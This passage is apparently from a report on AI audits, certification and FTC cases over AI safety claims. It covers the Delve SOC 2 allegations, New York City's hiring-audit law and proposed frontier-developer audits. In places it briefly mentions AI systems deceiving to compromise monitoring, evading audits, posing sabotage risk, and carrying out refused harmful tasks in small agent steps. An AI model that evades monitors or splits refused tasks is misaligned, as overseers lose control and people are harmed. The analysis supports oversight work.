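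Edelman attributes this to how little TRUSTe checked. A site could qualify largely on its own description of how it handled visitors' data, and TRUSTe had not revoked a seal over any of the more than 3,000 complaints it had received since 2003. Well-known companies gained little from the seal because people already trusted them, while a dubious site could gain a lot. The seal therefore did not meet Spence's condition for a useful signal.

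TRUSTe certified privacy policies and never promised that a site was free of spyware, but visitors could easily miss this distinction, just as a bank could mistake an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for an evaluation of a guardrail. Edelman also found that sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which checked applicants more carefully than TRUSTe did, were slightly more trustworthy than the average site.

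### The Delve case

The start-up Delve sold software to help companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits, and connected its customers with auditors. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

In December 2025 hundreds of Delve's customers received an anonymous email claiming that Delve had left a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of those customers published *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), a long analysis of the leaked files.

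#### The allegations

deepdelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, and that compliant audit firms signed them. Of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about scanning devices for security problems. Some drafts already had the auditor's final verdict although the customer had not yet supplied a description of its own company.

The shared sentence is weak evidence. Companies that use the same software often adopt the same template policies, so their descriptions of their security will look alike.

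The test results are harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports reached the same conclusions, including that the auditor could not test whether the company deleted departing customers' data because no customers had left. If each company had a 95 per cent chance of losing no customers during the period, the chance that none of the 259 lost any would be about one in 600,000 (0.95 to the power 259). All 259 reports were also missing the same word in a sentence about security incidents.

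However, these were drafts, and an honest auditor could have received one with placeholder results and replaced them after doing the tests. deepdelver says that auditors approved the reports unchanged, but only the final signed versions and the auditors' working papers could prove it.

The writer also says the sale had little to do with security. Delve cut its price for a SOC 2 report from $15,000 to $6,000 once the customer mentioned a competitor. For that price, Delve added certification to ISO 27001, an information security standard, and a 200-hour *penetration test*, in which specialists try to break into a system. Spending the whole $6,000 on the penetration test would have paid for testers at only $30 an hour and left nothing for the two audits. The customer says it received an automated scan instead of the penetration test.

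By this account, the customer was a victim but also partly at fault. It adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them, and it kept quiet when Delve's software gave false answers to the customer's prospective clients. Several of those prospective clients never opened the SOC 2 report. Others asked for the penetration test or the latest risk assessment, and the customer lost deals because it had nothing genuine to show them.

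#### Delve's reply

In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, blames a coordinated cyberattack by someone who bought Delve's service under false pretences. The statement calls the posts a mix of "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context", and describes policy templates as standard across the industry. Delve said in an earlier statement, reported by Infinity Compliance, that it had never signed an audit report and that independent auditors issued the final certifications.

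The last point does not address the main charge, that Delve wrote the conclusions and other firms signed them. How the files got out is also irrelevant to whether they are genuine.

#### What both sides accept

Delve acknowledges that its audit-tracking spreadsheet leaked. In an email that deepdelver reproduces, Kaushik told customers that the spreadsheet contained links to draft audit reports and that human error had made it public. Delve also acknowledges that it gave customers templates for board meetings and risk assessments, and has promised to make clear that these are only starting points.

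Kaushik concedes that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to" as it grew. The company removed some audit firms from its network, stopped all automation that interacts with audits, and offered every active customer a free new audit and penetration test. A Delve co-founder confirmed, in a report carried by Infinity Compliance, that Delve and the start-up programme Y Combinator have parted ways. The decision to stop the automation suggests that Delve's auditors had not worked entirely independently, though none of this is an admission of fraud.

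IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) says that if the certifications are flawed, companies that relied on them may face the legal and regulatory consequences even if they did nothing wrong. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights argues that the underlying problem predates Delve, because the software industry was already promising to complete months of audit work in days, but that Delve may have "industrialized" it.

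#### What the accountants' body did next

AICPA has since changed how it supervises SOC 2 work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the same pattern, without mentioning Delve: some accounting firms rely too heavily on outside software and issue reports with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. AICPA considers such work below professional standards.

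In May 2026 AICPA warned peer reviewers that reviewing a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. This is sensible, because a copied report can look fine until someone compares it with another. Reviewers who see warning signs, such as implausibly short timetables, may now select about five files from different partners in the firm and compare them with one another and with earlier years. AICPA also planned to contact the reviewers of SOC 2 firms early in each review, starting in June. A firm that does badly may have to revise its quality controls or let an outsider check its finished work.

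These measures should make wholesale copying riskier, but they work slowly. A firm that has just passed has about three years until its next review, and a new firm ordinarily has 18 months before its first. Peer review also covers only accountants, not the software companies that send them customers.

Large buyers can run a similar check themselves. A bank with fifty suppliers probably has fifty SOC 2 reports on file and can search them for identical test results, including identical mistakes.

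### What makes a certificate informative

The most useful feature of a certificate is a test of outcomes. A certifier that attacks a guardrail and reports how many attacks succeeded measures something the bank cares about. Edelman could show that the TRUSTe seal was misleading only because SiteAdvisor had measured what websites did to their visitors.

A certifier must also turn some applicants away, and a high pass rate can be a sign that it rejects too few. Suppose 50 of every 100 products submitted are ineffective and the certifier passes 98. Even if all 50 effective products pass, so do 48 of the ineffective ones. A high pass rate can also have an innocent explanation, since weak companies may not apply and others fix their faults before the audit. Buyers should therefore ask how many applicants failed at the first attempt and what they had to change. deepdelver says Delve's staff tried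 to reassure the customer by saying that Delve had never failed an audit, which should have been a warning.

How often a certifier retests should depend on how quickly the thing it certifies changes. A yearly check is reasonable for a company's management routines, which change slowly, but too infrequent for an AI agent whose developer updates the model every few months. Testing the agent every quarter would be better, and testing it after each major update would be better still.

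Publishing a certificate's scope costs the certifier almost nothing and prevents the most common misunderstanding. The scope should identify the product and version, the period covered, and what the certifier left out. SOC 2 reports cover much of this well, although companies usually share them only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. AI certifiers could publish the scope and main results and withhold details that would help an attacker.

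Accreditation helps protect buyers against incompetent or biased certifiers if the accreditor examines the certifiers' actual work and can withdraw approval. On its own, it is the weakest of these features for a buyer of safety products, because a competent certifier may still be checking something other than the product.

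## Outside audits required by law or promised by companies

Certificates are mostly voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can go without one. A law that requires every company to commission and publish an audit should prevent this, and it would also bring auditors customers. New York City passed such a law for AI hiring tools, but few employers have published an audit, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the others are breaking the law.

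### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and applies to software that scores, ranks or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer using such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex and race. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

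The central calculation is the *impact ratio*. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that passes 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although the figure may help someone sue the employer under other laws.

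For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell students looked for audit results as a job seeker would. In autumn 2023, they searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice about their tools. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

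Gerchick's team ran a longer search, which took hundreds of hours, and found more audits but not many more employers. By November 2024 it had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants. Not all such software falls under the law, so comparing the two percentages overstates the shortfall by an unknown amount.

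### Why employers could stay silent

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law would cover a tool if its score counted for 40 per cent of a decision and two interviews counted for 30 per cent each, but not if the score counted for 30 per cent and one of the interviews for 40. The tool may be just as biased in either case.

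Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its hiring tools. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion "unfettered". An earlier draft of the law covered most automated hiring tools, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. Gerchick's team cites research that found industry lobbying had shaped the final definition.

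Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may have an audit it prefers not to show. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had decided not to use them for New York jobs, so the law affected at least one employer's behaviour without producing an audit.

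The argument that good sellers will publish their results and expose the rest assumes that people will see a failure to publish as a bad sign. Job applicants have no reason to do so here, because an employer that publishes nothing may simply not use hiring software.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. A single continuing violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Lawyers may therefore advise clients that hiding a bad audit is safer than posting it. Several auditors said in a companion study that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to post the audits.

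The published results fit this account. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright's team collected were below 0.8, but auditors in the companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Auditors gain business if employers worry about bias, so their impression is weak evidence by itself. However, one employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began. The employer may have had an innocent reason, such as no longer using the tool in New York, but it did not reply when the researchers asked.

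Even a published audit may reveal little about the employer's own hiring. The rules let employers that use the same software pool their data, so a report can mostly describe other companies' applicants. Many applicants also leave their sex or race blank. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.9, and rejects another 40 people who did not state their sex. If all 40 were women, the true ratio would be 0.64. That is the worst case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that such missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

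They recommend a central public register, a standard format and a rule that employers keep old audits online, since some had overwritten last year's report with this year's. A register would save researchers a lot of searching, but it would solve null compliance only if employers that consider themselves exempt also had to file something, such as a signed statement of which tools they use and how much weight they give each one. An inspector could then check whether the statement was true.

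### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints and received only two about hiring tools, according to Hoodline (2026). Applicants seldom know that software has scored them, and those who did know had trouble complaining. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department.

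The department had also checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Some concerned the auditor's independence, the data or the way the company had posted its results. DLA Piper adds that the department had not followed its own formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

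Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies were on the list because researchers had already found their published audits. The 17 problems therefore come from employers that had at least tried to comply. The review does not estimate how many employers failed to publish a required audit.

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints and closer technical checks, but declined to set up a process for finding violators that nobody has complained about, citing limited resources and no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because a department that waits for complaints will not find much evidence. Wright's team had thought that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but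 the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that sells help with these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale told clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect tougher enforcement from the department, which has a new commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission, a bigger budget and a new research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. More inspectors would help, but they would still have to find out how much weight each employer gives to a score, which may require interviewing the people who make the hiring decisions.

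### Auditing a whole developer

An audit of a hiring tool examines one product for one kind of fault, but the developers of the most advanced AI models, often called *frontier* developers, run many models at once and change them constantly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that auditors examine each of these companies as a whole. Auditors would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover the risks of misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

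The case for examining the whole company is that an accurate audit of one system can still miss serious dangers. A developer's public chatbot may have strong safeguards while its staff use a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions. Someone may change a filter or connect a new tool soon after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, for instance when a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation carries out the same task in small steps as an agent. Strong safeguards on the public service also do little good if a thief can copy the model from the company's servers and run it without them.

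The auditor would therefore also look at the company's computing hardware and at how its managers make decisions. The hardware check is partly to see whether the company is training undisclosed models. Interviews matter because a written rule that staff must test a model before release does not show what they do when a deadline is close.

Audits would come in four grades, which Brundage's team calls AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

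| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What could still escape notice | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, with its filters on and off, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Parts of the inner workings of key systems, training logs, incident records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
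| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The team recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 it considered AAL-1 already feasible and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. It thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. The team acknowledges that the cost estimates are loose. Some of the techniques do not exist yet, such as reliable ways to prove what a company has used its chips for.

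The levels measure how sure the auditor is of its conclusion, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are poor. A customer who sees "AAL-2" in an advertisement could easily mistake it for a safety grade, so the conclusion has to appear next to the level.

Choosing a standard to audit against is harder. Brundage and colleagues note that existing rules mostly require a developer to have a safety policy but say little about what it must contain. A company can therefore write a vague policy and comply with it fully. Local Law 144 has a similar weakness, since it requires employers to report an impact ratio but not to meet a particular one.

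The proposal also calls for oversight of the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron to inspect the auditors of listed companies. An equivalent for AI would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, impose fines, and have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to see whether the conclusions match. Most countries have no such body for AI, and creating one with real powers requires legislation. Oversight may not remove auditors' conflicts of interest, which have persisted in financial auditing despite the reforms that followed Enron.

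Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that could gain from a larger audit market, including METR, Apollo Research, AIUC and the testing company UL Solutions. The paper states that its authors do not necessarily agree with all of it.

### What AVERI and METR accept from developers

Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes this kind of auditing and relies on donations. When AVERI launched in January 2026, Fortune reported that its donors included current and former employees of frontier developers, though no executives. Such gifts threaten AVERI's independence less than a contract with a developer would. But employees of these developers often hold shares in them, so it would be worth disclosing the name of any employee who makes a large gift.

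METR takes no money from developers but accepts access, sometimes to confidential documents. This access has produced some of the closest outside scrutiny so far. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. It also read the unredacted version of a related document, so it could judge whether Anthropic had good reasons for its cuts to the public version. Brundage's team counts the sabotage review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR staff co-wrote the team's paper, so they helped grade their own organisation's work, though AAL-1 is the lowest of the four grades.

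Evaluators can depend on developers for access almost as much as for money. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to share its next model, leaving the evaluator with little to evaluate. Most evaluators get no more access than an ordinary customer. Those with more usually work under confidential contracts that give the developer a large say over timing, scope and what they may publish. In December 2025, METR, AVERI and six other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common terms. Under its first standard, payment must not depend on the result, and evaluators should choose their own methods and disclose conflicts of interest.

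There are also very few people to do this work. Brundage's team estimates that specialised non-profits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff assessing the safety of frontier AI.

### The White House accord

Demand for them grew suddenly in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September the White House released an accord under which AI companies promised to monitor their models, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December they agreed to dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

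- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The commitments are voluntary. They name no auditors and set no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The auditors are also due to start a month before there are standards to audit against. A company might ask its new auditor to help write the standards, in which case the auditor would be checking its own work.

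Six AAL-2 audits would cost about $6 million by the paper's estimate, a trivial sum for companies of this size. Finding enough skilled staff would be harder. If each audit needed ten experienced people for six months, the six audits together would occupy 60 of the few hundred experienced specialists, many of whom already have other work.

Desai (2026), the chief executive of Schellman, makes the more basic objection in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, or agree to a scope that leaves out the largest risks, and customers might still read a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

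A-LIGN, another audit firm, published a similar argument, which describes the lemons problem from the seller's side. The summary of Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) says that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't."

Both firms sell audits, and rules on who may do the work could shut out their competitors. Schellman would probably do well under rules based on accounting and security practice, while a small group that specialises in testing models for deception might not. Desai discloses this interest and argues that developers need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals. The objection is sound regardless of the interest behind it, because readers can check that the definitions are missing. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent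 review of quality, but all of these would leave the developer choosing and paying its auditor.

### Requirements in Illinois and the European Union

Illinois has gone further than the accord by making audits compulsory. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, which leaves time to train auditors and agree on standards. At the present pace of AI development, though, auditors will be examining systems several generations newer than those of 2026.

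The European Union's AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk, but the companies that supply them can generally assess their own compliance. New York City therefore requires more outside checking of these tools than the EU does. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* notes that a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest online platforms to undergo audits.

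Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a voluntary Code of Practice, and those that follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. The Code requires independent external evaluations, including after a model is on the market. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, many developers had signed, but Meta and the Chinese developers had not.

The requirement also applies only as far as a developer can find qualified evaluators. This is reasonable while there are so few, but it gives developers some of the discretion that weakened Local Law 144. A company that wants to avoid an evaluation has a reason to define "qualified" strictly. Regulators could limit that discretion by publishing a list of evaluators they consider qualified and asking any company that says it found none to show whom it approached.

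### Ways to make auditors more independent

*Accreditation* addresses auditors' competence. Brundage's team proposes tiers, with separate endorsements for fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, and would let unaccredited people do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor. Academic researchers could train for the work alongside their studies. The main criticism, supported by the example of Gujarat's certified auditors, is that accreditation does little to change auditors' incentives. If introduced too early, it could also shrink an already small profession and reward knowledge of methods that will soon be outdated.

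Ordinary independence rules are hard to apply when there are so few clients. In other fields, regulators often worry when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees. A firm that audited only the six companies in the accord, for equal fees, would get about 17 per cent from each and exceed both limits. It could take on other customers, or regulators could set a higher limit for AI. Many experts also own shares in frontier developers. The paper's compromise is to bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and to require the rest of the team to disclose theirs.

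*Central payment* changes the incentive itself. The money could come from a levy on developers, a fund that a regulator runs, insurers, or large customers in sensitive industries. Auditors then risk less by reporting an unwelcome finding, especially if the fund also chooses who audits whom. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that such a change can work, though it did not test central payment alone. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular model, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026, which is also when the six companies are due to have hired auditors.

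Critics of central payment usually say that it moves the power over auditors to whoever runs the fund. A government could withhold money from an auditor that embarrassed a favoured company, and an industry body could pick lenient auditors. Central payment would also have to come with a legal right of access because, as METR's position shows, an auditor that the developer doesn't pay still needs the developer to give it access.

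*Rotation* means that a company must change its auditor every few years. It limits how friendly the two can become, and a new auditor may notice what the last one missed or ignored. But Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were misreporting on a large scale. An auditor who will lose one client anyway still wants other companies to see them as easy to work with. Rotation also conflicts with the higher assurance levels, which depend on a lead auditor getting to know a company over several years. American rules on financial audits require the lead partner to change every five years but let the firm stay. That would suit AI better while there are few audit firms.

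*Licensed private verifiers* would take over part of the regulator's job. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the results they want and license private companies as regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to buy regulation from one of these companies but could choose which. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients did too much harm.

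Critics worry that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. The threat of losing their licences would discourage private regulators from being lenient fairly well for common harms, such as fraud or false medical advice, because the government can count these harms and compare one regulator's clients with another's. The threat would work poorly for catastrophes, because lax and strict regulators would probably both have clean records for years, until a disaster revealed the difference. For those risks, the government would have to inspect the private regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to let it do without.

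California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, would reward developers for voluntary certification. The state would approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The danger is that the developers most likely to cause harm would value this protection most and look for the easiest certifier, much as dubious websites once bought privacy seals. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving broad protection in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for any protection is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that the best available safeguards could not have prevented.

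## Legal cases over safety claims made to buyers

A company can sell a safety product in the United States without an audit or certificate, but it needs evidence for its factual claims about the product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, has enforced this rule against the makers of a weapons scanner, face recognition software and a detector of AI-written text. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

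### What a seller must be able to show

Federal law forbids deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it matters to customers and is likely to mislead those who act reasonably. The FTC does not have to prove that the claim fooled any particular customer, as the campaign group Free Press (2026) notes in discussing the agency's AI policy.

*Substantiation* is the evidence a seller must hold before making a factual claim. Under a policy statement by the FTC (1984), a seller that advertises "tests prove" must already have tests that prove the claim. For other factual claims, the seller needs a "reasonable basis". The evidence required depends on what experts in the field consider adequate, what the evidence would cost, how useful the claim is if true and how harmful if false. Safety claims generally need more support than other claims, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's guide,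 *Advertising and Marketing Standards*.

A seller that advertises a 98 per cent detection rate without testing breaks the rule even if a later test finds exactly 98 per cent, because it had no basis for the claim at the time. The FTC says it will often decline to sue in such cases.

Suppose a guardrail maker tests its product against 100 attacks, the product catches 98, and the maker advertises that it "detects 98% of attacks". With a sample that small, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 93%. The claim also suggests that the product will do as well against whatever attacks a customer faces, but the maker has tested only the attacks it chose. "Caught 98 of 100 known jailbreaks in our June test" would be much easier to defend.

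A claim that a product is "free of bias" is harder to support, because no test can show that two error rates are exactly equal. Suppose face recognition software fails on 1 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women. A tester would need about 5,000 men and 5,000 women to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a failure rate half a percentage point higher for women.

Applied to typical advertisements, the rule works roughly like this:

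| Claim | Evidence the seller would need first |
|---|---|
| "Detects 98% of attacks" | A large enough test on attacks like those customers face |
| "Free of bias" | Error rates for each group, though probably no test could support these words |
| "Independent tests prove it works" | Tests with that result, by people the seller did not influence |
| "Certified safe" | Evidence of safety as well as the certificate |
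| "Smarter protection for your business" | Probably none, because the phrase is too vague to test |

The FTC does not have to accept an industry body's approval as proof, so a certificate would not automatically protect a seller that exaggerated. It is less clear how much testing an AI product needs. The law firm Crowell & Moring tells clients in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards are still developing but will probably require information about how the company trained and tested its model.

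### Evolv's weapons scanner

Evolv's Express is a walk-through scanner that uses AI to tell weapons from harmless belongings. More than 800 American schools had one by 2024. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that Express would detect all weapons, raise fewer false alarms than metal detectors and cut labour costs by 70 per cent.

In October 2022, an Express scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the scanner more sensitive, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50 per cent. At that rate, a school with 1,000 unarmed pupils would have to check about 500 of them every morning, which would use up much of the promised saving on staff.

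The FTC also objected to how Evolv advertised a test by a sports security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi. Evolv called the centre a "fully independent third party". Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, says the FTC alleged that Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. NBC Chicago reports that Evolv released a 25-page report but withheld a 52-page one, in which the scanner detected most guns but only 58 per cent of knives. As in the Delve allegations, customers thought the conclusions they were reading were independent.

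Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a court approved the order in December 2024. Under the terms attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may make claims about detection, false alarms, labour costs or test results only if it has enough support for them "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence". A guardrail maker under the same order could not advertise the best of ten benchmark results and ignore the other nine.

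The order also let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days or had bought 15 or more scanners, presumably because they were better able to judge the product. But as with the bank's trial of a guardrail, a pilot would show little about what the scanner missed unless the school tested it with knives.

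Schools that cancelled owed no further fees but got no refund. Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, attributes the lack of refunds to a 2021 Supreme Court ruling that the legal provision the FTC used here allows only orders about present and future conduct. He thought even the right to cancel was "on the very edge" of the agency's authority, and another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, dissented from that part of the order.

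Evolv said it was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology", according to Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*. This is a fair description of the case. The FTC argued only that the scanner did not live up to its advertising, and it could still be better than no scanner.

### IntelliVision's "zero" bias

In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision Technologies of claiming without evidence that its face recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias" and was among the most accurate on the market. Results from NIST, the US standards agency, undermined these claims, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. IntelliVision had also said that it trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people. The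 FTC also found inadequate support for the company's claim that no photo or video could fool the system.

The FTC's order against IntelliVision requires "competent and reliable testing" behind any claim that the company's software is unbiased, as Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024) reports. The order lasts 20 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. It regulates what IntelliVision says about its software, so the company could keep selling the same software if it made more modest claims in its advertising.

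NIST's tests made this case easier to bring because they gave the FTC results that did not come from the seller. To investigate a guardrail, the agency would probably have to rely on academic benchmarks such as BELLS or pay for new tests.

### Workado's 98 per cent

Workado advertised that its detector could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98 per cent accuracy. It said it had developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model could reliably classify only academic writing, whereas Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text. The model was about 53 per cent accurate on non-academic text.

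The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said the product "did no better than a coin toss", but the agency's documents describe the 53 per cent figure in two ways. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) gives it as the accuracy on AI-generated text. A detector that caught 53 per cent of AI text and never flagged human writing would be far better than a coin toss. The FTC's announcement of the case gives the figure as the accuracy on general content, which fits the comparison better. Under either description, Workado had no support for its 98 per cent claim.

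This case is the closest to the lemons problem. The bureau's head complained that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate sellers to reach customers, which is much the same argument Akerlof made about used cars.

The FTC voted 3–0 to finalize the order. Workado must have competent and reliable evidence for its claims, keep that evidence on file and notify eligible customers. The proposed order also required it to describe the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. This is the most useful term for buyers because they could read about the evidence without waiting for the FTC to investigate. The agency announced no fine for the original claim, but each violation of the order could cost Workado up to $53,088.

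### accessiBe's automatic compliance

accessiBe sells software that is supposed to make websites usable by people with disabilities. In April 2025 it agreed to pay $1 million over allegations that it had misrepresented whether its AI tools could make a website comply with accessibility guidelines, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The FTC also accused it of presenting paid reviews as independent opinions.

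The customers were website owners, who often cannot tell whether a blind visitor's screen-reading software works on their pages. The visitor finds out immediately but did not choose the product. A system that collects complaints only from customers would therefore miss much of the harm.

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Texas brought the case most relevant to severe errors, against Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI system that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff. At least four large Texas hospitals had given the company patient data. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is something the AI made up. The state's attorney general said the company's figures were probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals about how safe the product was. Pieces denied breaking the law and stood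 by its figures when it settled in September 2024.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe error, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes per summary, this would take a doctor 25,000 hours. The result would also depend on what counts as "severe", which Pieces could define for itself.

For five years under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must explain what the figure means and how it calculated it, or have an independent auditor confirm it. Pieces must also tell customers about known or foreseeable harmful uses of its products, but it paid no fine.

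### The order that the FTC withdrew

The FTC can also cancel its own orders. In 2024 it imposed one on Rytr, which sells AI writing tools, over a feature that let users generate fake reviews. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025 because it concluded that the complaint did not meet the law's requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation. This was the first order set aside under a White House plan for the agency to review all its existing orders, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

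The withdrawal of the Rytr order does not suggest that sellers may now exaggerate. The Rytr case was about what users might do with the tool, whereas the cases against Evolv, IntelliVision, Workado and accessiBe were about what the companies said. *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*, by the law firm Wiggin and Dana, quotes the agency's promise to keep pursuing those who deceive consumers about what their AI can do. The FTC also brought the Workado case under its present leadership.

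### The 2026 cases against AI developers

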